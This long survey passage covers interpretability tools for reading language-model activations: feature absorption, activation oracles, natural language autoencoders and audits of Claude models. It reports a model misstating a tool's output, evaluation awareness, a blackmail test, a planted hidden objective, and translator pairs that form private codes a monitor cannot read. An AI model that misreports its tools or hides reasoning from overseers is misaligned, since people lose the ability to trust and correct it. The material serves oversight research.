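Dictionaries of different sizes often disagree because a general feature in the smaller one becomes several specific features in the larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has clear right answers. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both labels are accurate and a researcher can use the two features together, so splitting like this needn't mislead anyone.

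Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though a probe could identify the word's first letter from the same activations and the model could spell the word.

The first-letter information for "short" came from feature 1085, which is active on that word and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity, but feature 1085 was about five times as active on this word, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. A researcher testing only feature 6510 would probably conclude that its label was slightly wrong, or that the model didn't represent the first letter of "short".

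Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Disabling feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than disabling any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, disabling the feature no longer had a significant effect. For that word, the specific feature was supplying the first-letter information that the general feature normally supplies.

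The objective favours this arrangement because it lowers the total feature strength, just as it can favour one north-east unit over separate units for north and east. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum, two separate features need strengths adding up to 2. A "short" feature that points along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, provided the "starts with S" feature is inactive.

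Chanin and colleagues showed the same effect with four planted features. When the features were active independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then made one feature active only when a more general one was, just as "short" occurs only when a word starts with S. The autoencoder's unit for the general feature then stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. With the frequencies they used, it missed a fifth of the cases where the general feature was present.

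They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

A label that lists exceptions as they turn up, such as "starts with S, except for *short*", might describe the feature's activity very accurately. But the exceptions depend on which words have their own features, and nothing about the letter S explains them. Another dictionary for the same language model could have different exceptions. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might not respond to a particular kind of deception that has its own feature, and an auditor watching only the general feature would miss those cases.

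### Whether larger dictionaries reach basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical units. They require the set to be unique and complete, and each unit to be atomic, meaning that it can't be broken down into others.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was then counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest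 features in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for rugby into parts including sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

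These parts were similar to features in ordinary dictionaries of about the same small size. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the feature's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The breakdown is informative but inexact, since the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein that no mixture of general features captures. The evidence against atomic features is therefore weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete.

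Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and leave open whether canonical units exist that another method could find.

### Agreement across models and attempts to improve it

There is also evidence that different language models share some structure. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues showing that the spaces spanned by features are similar even across models, and Lim and colleagues add that this holds especially in middle layers. The Othello networks that learned similar board features are further evidence. But two dictionaries can span similar spaces without having the same features, just as different axes can describe the same plane. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2026 reanalysis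 in which much of the apparent global convergence between networks disappeared after calibration, while agreement about which items are close to one another remained.

Several methods are designed to make the dictionaries themselves agree. Gerasimov and colleagues list some from 2025, including one that ties features to examples in the data and one that trains the autoencoder on text generated by the language model. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the autoencoder's weights. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn the hierarchy between general and specific features, and still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption and splitting.

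Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reproduced the activations almost as well. However, the extra training moved some features towards less reproducible directions, apparently because those directions improved reconstruction.

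Runs that agree more aren't always more accurate. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, autoencoders had 160 features to represent 80 planted ones. Their average similarity to the planted features was 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77, because each run could end up with any of several good matches. Every run might also contain the same error. Absorption lowers the penalty whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" feature could appear in every run with a gap in it.

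### Labels for one dictionary or a translation between them

One response is to accept that a label applies only to the dictionary it was made for. Paulo and Belrose call the features a pragmatically useful decomposition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, advises researchers to present them as one valid approximation and to report their stability across seeds. This is enough for many purposes. For example, inhibiting the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the model's leading suggestion, and that result holds regardless of what another dictionary contains.

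Partial agreement between runs is not enough to support claims about what a model lacks. If an auditor finds no feature for a hidden goal, another run might still have one, as with the Supreme Court citations. Partial agreement also doesn't let researchers reuse labels. Song and colleagues point out that researchers who retrain an inconsistent autoencoder have to find and label its features again.

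The alternative is to require a rule that translates one dictionary into another, and parts of such a rule exist. One-to-one matching covers the stable features. Leask and colleagues also swapped groups of related features between dictionaries of different sizes, which improved reconstruction on average, so a group can have a counterpart even when its individual features don't. For unstable features, the counterpart may be a shared subspace. Features that are new in the larger dictionary have no translation in the smaller one.

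It is less certain that a matched feature has the same effect in both dictionaries. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, but they didn't test the features' effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test that compares the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair. In the image network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper doesn't establish whether a feature that passes would keep its name in the other dictionary.

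Even a complete translation between dictionaries would not show what their features mean in human concepts. It could match a feature in one dictionary to two in another, and people could still give all three the same wrong label. But comparing dictionaries takes less labeling than translating every feature into human concepts. To check one important label, a researcher can retrain the autoencoder a few times, look for the feature in each new dictionary, and see which other features are active on the cases it misses. The researcher has to search every dictionary in full, but only has to label the features that turn up.

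## Training a general translator from activations to text

Several groups have trained language models to translate activations into English. Such a translator has to pair activations with statements that people understand, whereas a rule for matching two dictionaries does not. The obvious way to train one is on cases where someone already knows the right answer.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained why training a general translator may fail. In its example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, and ARC asked how to train an extra component, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions about it truthfully.

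Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. People label many simple cases by whether the diamond is safe, then train the reporter on those labels. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a competition for solutions, distinguishes two kinds of mapping this training could produce. A direct translator converts the model's own representation of the diamond into an answer. A human simulator predicts what the cameras will show and what a person would conclude from that. Both answer every training case correctly, because people labeled only cases they could judge. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "stolen" and the human simulator answers "safe".

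More tests of the same kind can't tell the two apart, because people can score only the cases they understand. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the model's state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the camera pictures. Its answers would change whenever the state changed, but they wouldn't translate anything in the state.

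A single truth probe has a similar weakness, because it may have learned to detect what most people believe rather than what is true. The weakness is more serious in a general translator, whose main purpose is to describe states that nobody can check.

### Whole propositions in small worlds

Researchers can make the problem easier by building the translator from parts and testing it in a world they defined themselves. Feng and colleagues did this with the compositional probes that produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The texts "Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France" and "Greg lives in France and Laura lives in Italy" contain the same names and countries, so a list of active concepts would be identical for both. Only the probe that matches names to countries can distinguish them.

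*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes another way to read propositions. The texts were about beakers of coloured liquid and what somebody did with them. To find out what the second beaker held at the end, the researchers wrote each possible answer as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", and had the language model encode it. A trained classifier then chose the encoded sentence that best fitted the activations on the words that had introduced the second beaker. Because the propositions are supplied as text, this method doesn't need a new probe for each one.

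The researchers knew every fact in these worlds, so both schemes are easy to check. The schemes are also narrow, because someone has to choose the kinds of object and relation beforehand.

### Models that answer questions about activations

LatentQA, developed by Pan and colleagues, uses ordinary questions instead of the list of propositions. The translator is a language model that receives activations and a question about them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the researchers made the training data by giving the target model prompts designed to produce some attribute, such as a persona or a goal, and storing the activations. Another language model wrote the prompts, along with questions about the attribute and the correct answers. The translator then learned to answer these questions from the activations. The survey lists the generality of the learned translation as an open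 problem.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a translator could answer questions very different from those it was trained on. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were questions from seven classification tasks, such as "Is this statement true?" For the rest, the translator received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after it. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

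The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation h at the placeholder to

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation from the target model. This gives every inserted activation the same length as the one already there, whichever layer it came from.

One test used 20 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model. Neither the prompts nor the models' replies revealed the word, so the oracle had to find it in the activations. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another test, the prompts contained coded instructions that the model followed without mentioning them. There the oracle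 scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

Karvonen and colleagues used four such tasks. On all four, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that examine internals, and on three they also did at least as well as methods that only question the model. Variety in the training data seems to have helped, because ten of twelve combinations of model and task did best with the full mixture.

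These held-out tests are of a new kind, and they bear directly on ARC's worry that a translator might only guess what a reader would conclude from the conversation. Such a translator should not find a word that the conversation conceals. But the oracle named the wrong word about four times in five. The researchers could count these errors because they knew the secrets, but someone investigating an ordinary model would not know which answers to believe.

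### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle to answer questions about a model's state requires examples where researchers know what the state contains. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a text description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it, so researchers don't need to know the right description beforehand. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

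Both models start as copies of the target model. Let h be an activation from layer l, scaled to length 1. The verbaliser's prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder, whose embedding the researchers replace with a rescaled copy of h. It then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the first l layers of the model. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its last activation into the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error

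L = E‖h − ĥ‖².

The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, stored the last activation, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text. They asked it for the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. One text about Korean history broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Its summary mentioned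 the unfinished name, the formal chronicle style, and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe.

The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The researchers then trained the pair to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that led to smaller reconstruction errors earned higher rewards. A penalty kept its writing close to the style of the warm start. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, training raised it from 0.38 to 0.71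 in a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

The warm start brings back part of ARC's problem. The summaries are a language model's guesses, from the text alone, about what another model's activations represent, so they are close to what a human simulator would produce. Later training corrects a wrong guess only if the correction improves the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

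### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Nobody knows everything an activation encodes, so the researchers built five tests around information they could expect it to contain. They trained natural language autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and test scores improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so it had most of that ability before the reinforcement learning.

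Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are useful for comparing verbalisers, but they don't show that reading the activation was necessary. Earlier translators had the same problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the usual tasks can be solved without access to the target model's internals, as cited in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

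The researchers also checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions contained hidden information that the reconstructor was using. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a work called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text did not name. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against that text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions became more accurate.

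Two signs help a reader judge whether a claim in a description is true, though neither is reliable for an individual claim. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, and claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on individual statements. They established both signs using claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. It is uncertain whether the signs work equally well for claims about what the model is planning.

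The verbaliser does have one advantage over an oracle because it gets the same prompt for every activation, so a theme it mentions is less likely to come from the prompt. An oracle's question suggests what kind of answer to give. When the researchers trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording shifted the scores by about 10%. Asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented a reason about making brand names easy to remember.

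Training a verbaliser also seems to teach it something about reading activations in general. Verbalisers retrained to answer questions did better than a model trained only on the questions. But a simpler first stage, training the model to reproduce the preceding tokens from an activation, often worked about as well and used less compute.

### Editing a description to change the model

Testing a description's claims about the model's plans requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built on Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

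The researchers rewrote this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They took the difference Δ between the two and added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

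They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when applied at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. The failure in Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, a plan spread over several tokens, or errors in the reconstruction.

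Because the edited text contains the word "mouse", the edit might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and edited the activation as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit of the same kind. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influences the choice of number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the effect didn't seem to appear through the public version of the model.

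### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be good enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. They give the example of an invented description, which states that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the listed words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction.

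They call the part about the words an identifying clause and the part about the model's purpose a characterising clause. The deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the input, not characterising clauses. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" show a causal link between the activation and the output. But the edited state in the reward experiment might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

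Šekrst and Geld report no experiments of their own. Denamganaï (2026) tested a similar idea in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a publicly released pair for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. He used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then chose the description whose activation was closest to the real one.

The judge chose the verbaliser's description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It also matched a description to the right activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the description. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The judge chose the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval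 runs from 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

The measured angles show why the score misses such a change:

| What replaces the original description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| The same description with one false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| A light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| The description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

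The reconstruction from the original description is about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one word of the description moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to that gap, so the gap grows by only about 0.06 degrees. A paraphrase with nothing false in it widens the gap more, because it changes more words.

The experiment is small, with one pair of models and 35 conversations in the main comparison. It also assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. Since such descriptions often contain false details, some of the edits may have replaced one falsehood with another, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment tests only the reconstruction error as a score, so a verbaliser could be right about trademarks even if that error can't confirm it. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so a person with the transcript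 could have checked them directly.

Dingeto reached a similar result with a released pair for the same model. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the method detected only 28% of cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. He also trained probes on the activations. After correction for chance, the probes' accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general topic. Many details were therefore probably missing from the activation, which would explain why the verbaliser gets themes right but invents specifics.

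Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial models, where the contents of each activation were known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. For example, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever a story contains a dog, and the reconstructor would learn to decode "red" as "dog". Such a code resembles ARC's random seed, since the text varies with the activation without translating it. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

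Nobody has shown that the large translators rely on such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them, and Denamganaï did not find the private dialect he had expected. In his test, an outside model rewrote the descriptions, and the typical damage was 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. But about 5% of the rewrites did much more damage, and he could not tell which ones by reading them.

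To make the descriptions usable despite this, Šekrst and Geld propose listing identifying and characterising claims separately in a report, and testing the characterising ones by intervention before relying on them in an audit. The method used for the rabbit edit would be enough. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support that claim. Otherwise, the researcher can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

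Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the translator's descriptions as hypotheses and corroborate them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that corroboration is hardest for hidden goals and deception, because there is no independent record of the truth for an ordinary model. Each important claim still has to be tested separately, even though the same rule produces all the descriptions.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) report trying to label single features by giving a verbaliser the directions of sparse autoencoder features in place of activations. This sometimes produced reasonable labels, though they don't know why. When they passed existing labels through the reconstructor and compared the results with the features' directions, the scores were almost always very bad. They call the trial unscientific. A feature's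 direction is only one part of an activation, so the poor scores may mean that the reconstructor doesn't work on inputs so unlike those it was trained on.

### Training the model so that its activations are readable

If a detail is missing from an activation, no translator can recover it. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target model. In July 2026 he described a method called RECAP, which trains small linear classifiers together with the model. The classifiers read the activations at one layer and predict content that the researchers have chosen, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text. The model then minimises

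L_LM + w · L_heads,

where L_LM is its usual error in predicting text, L_heads is the classifiers' error and w sets how much the classifiers count. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

In the artificial models, newly trained probes then detected the chosen content perfectly, and text prediction barely worsened. New verbalisers described the content accurately, and the private codes disappeared. Results for a real language model, Pythia-160M, were less complete. New probes found the chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. But only 44% of the words that a new verbaliser mentioned were present, up from 6% without the extra training, and the descriptions left out or misreported much of what the probe could detect.

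Dingeto proposes using a probe to check the claims that the verbaliser generates. He tested this against an adversary who inserted a false word into a description, choosing the edit that gave the best reconstruction score. The score then barely reflected the false word. The probe still ranked true words above false ones with an AUC of 0.95, whereas the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

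The protection covers only the content that researchers chose, and the trained model had no advantage on other words. The method also requires access during training, and the content stops being readable within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. Readable content also need not influence the model's behavior, which barely changed when the activation at the chosen point was replaced. RECAP therefore makes the translation easier to check but somewhat less general, because researchers must decide in advance which facts will be readable, as with ordinary probes.

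### How much of a model's state can be put into words

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained. These percentages don't measure how much meaning is missing, because a direction with little variance can still determine what the model does. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the length limit or an imperfect reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models can't put some of their information into words. For example, a model trained to have a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The translator also reads one activation from one layer at a time, so its descriptions don't show how the model combines information across layers. However, it may be able to read information stored in non-linear form,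 which linear probes and sparse autoencoders can miss.

Gurnee and colleagues translate activations into tokens from the model's own vocabulary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gong, Huang and Wang describe this method, the J-lens, in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). For each layer, researchers estimate a matrix J that records how a small change in an activation there affects the model's final layer, on average, at the same and later tokens. They multiply an activation by J and apply the model's usual output step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those the model is in a position to output, whether or not it does.

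The J-lens is general in that one matrix covers every activation at a layer, and nobody has to write labels. But it outputs only single tokens. For example, a model given a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should work out "black hole" before answering "event horizon". The J-lens shows only "black", which could also be part of "black coffee".

Gong and colleagues extend the method to phrases. A language model completes the top tokens into candidate concepts, such as "black hole". The method then derives a direction for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the activation. In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. For the contradictory puzzle, the method found "contradiction between the statements", although the answer gave no sign of it. Swapping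 one concept's direction for another's shifted the model's answers as expected, so these directions affect the output.

They tested the method on 2,400 sentences that hint at a concept without naming it. With the J-lens, the right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of the sentences on average across five models. A variant called the R-lens raised this to 54.5%. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for between 80% and 99% of the sentences, depending on the model and lens. Most of the misses therefore occurred because the search hadn't included the right concept among the candidates, so a concept's absence from a translator's output is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

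## Evidence from audits of language models

An audit investigates whether a model behaves safely and, if it doesn't, why. An unreliable translator can still help, because the auditor can check what it suggests. For example, if a description of the model's activations suggests a fault in the training data, the auditor can look for that fault without using the translator. Such checks test whether reading a real model's internals leads to true claims about how it was made or what it does.

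### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Anthropic gives an example in the model's system card (2026), the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests. A user in despair wrote in English at 3 AM that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

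The auditors used a translator to describe the activations on individual tokens. The tool is called an activation oracle in the system card, but it produced free descriptions instead of answering questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the case as an application of natural language autoencoders. At the word "next", before any mention of vodka, the tool described the text as one that "opens with Russian". At "sitting", its description referred to broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also activated at "next".

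When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the drink alone couldn't explain the switch. They then searched the descriptions of five transcripts for language names. The model had switched to a different language in each: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

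The model seemed to focus on the user's native language even when there was very little evidence of what it was. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to infer the original language from slight traces in the English and reply in it. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

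Finding the faulty training examples is strong corroboration, because the training data don't depend on anything the translator wrote. It doesn't prove that the examples caused the switching. Retraining the model without them would have tested this directly, but the researchers report only that they found them. The early activations could have encoded either "this user is Russian" or "the reply will be in Russian". The faulty examples could have produced either one, though repairing the data doesn't require knowing which.

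### A correct answer and a misreported tool

The same audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

Features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the auditors considered whether the model meant to deceive the user. An attribution graph then suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both the tool's answer and its own, but more strongly to its own.

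The translator's descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had given its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned it. One description in the Anthropic system card refers to an attempt "to provide a subtly wrong answer". This is literally false, because 491 was the right answer to the problem, though the model was wrong to present it as the tool's result. The descriptions also contained made-up details of the conversation, which the researchers could check against the transcript.

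The deception features may well have responded to something false in the answer, but their labels couldn't show whether the model intended to deceive. To find that out, the auditors needed to know when the features became active and where the answer had come from.

It is less clear how much the translator contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present its descriptions as the source of the explanation and the attribution graph as the check. But in the system card, the graph provides the explanation, and the descriptions support only the claim that the model afterwards associated its answer with deception. If the auditors already knew what the graph showed when they read the descriptions, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

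In a third case, the hypothesis clearly came first. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer. A description of a token in the problem statement included the words "the standard answer is 48", and an attribution graph traced the output to a feature for saying 48 that was active at the same stage. The researchers confirmed from the training records that the model had received higher rewards for answering 48.

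### Measuring suspicion of being tested

Auditors also want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave better during a test than with real users. A model sometimes writes down this suspicion, but it could also leave it unwritten. Nobody can observe an unwritten suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the translator's descriptions varied as they should if they tracked the suspicion.

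For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the translator describe the activation on each. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

Some of the results come from Anthropic's announcement of the method:

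| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% represents two of 50 transcripts, and in both the user was discussing how to design a test. Ten of the 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

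A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so rare mistakes add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would count about 5% of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on claude.ai means such mistakes must be rarer than about one in 5,000 there, but they could be more common on benchmark questions, which look more like tests.

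The researchers therefore made prompts from 11 tests more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction in the activations by comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

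These results support using the descriptions to compare groups of transcripts, but they don't show that 26% of the coding transcripts involved a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. Some of the descriptions counted as aware support this objection. One mentioned only that the text was consistent with SWE-bench's format, and a model could recognise a familiar benchmark question without forming any view about why someone had asked it.

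The experiment with the added direction is harder to explain by format alone, because only one of its two prompts mentioned testing. It suggests that the translator responds to a representation of testing. But a model can represent testing as a topic without representing itself as being tested.

The system card reports a test of whether such a representation affects the model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested, the model cooperated moderately more often with misuse and harmful instructions. Random directions had much smaller effects. In three other tests, including one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, harmful behaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic adds that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it might do the same with real users. These results are evidence about the suppressed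 direction, and the translator's descriptions of other transcripts could still be wrong.

The blackmail test also exposed a weakness in the measurement. The system card reports very high rates of unwritten suspicion in this test, but in the later paper the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote its suspicion down. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to sampling only 50 tokens from a long response. Changes to the translator or the grader could also have contributed to the difference from the system card. The researchers recommend using the rates only for comparison.

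### Models with a planted objective

An audit of a model with a planted secret can be checked against a known answer. The best-known such model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models, which score answers during training, would rate highly.

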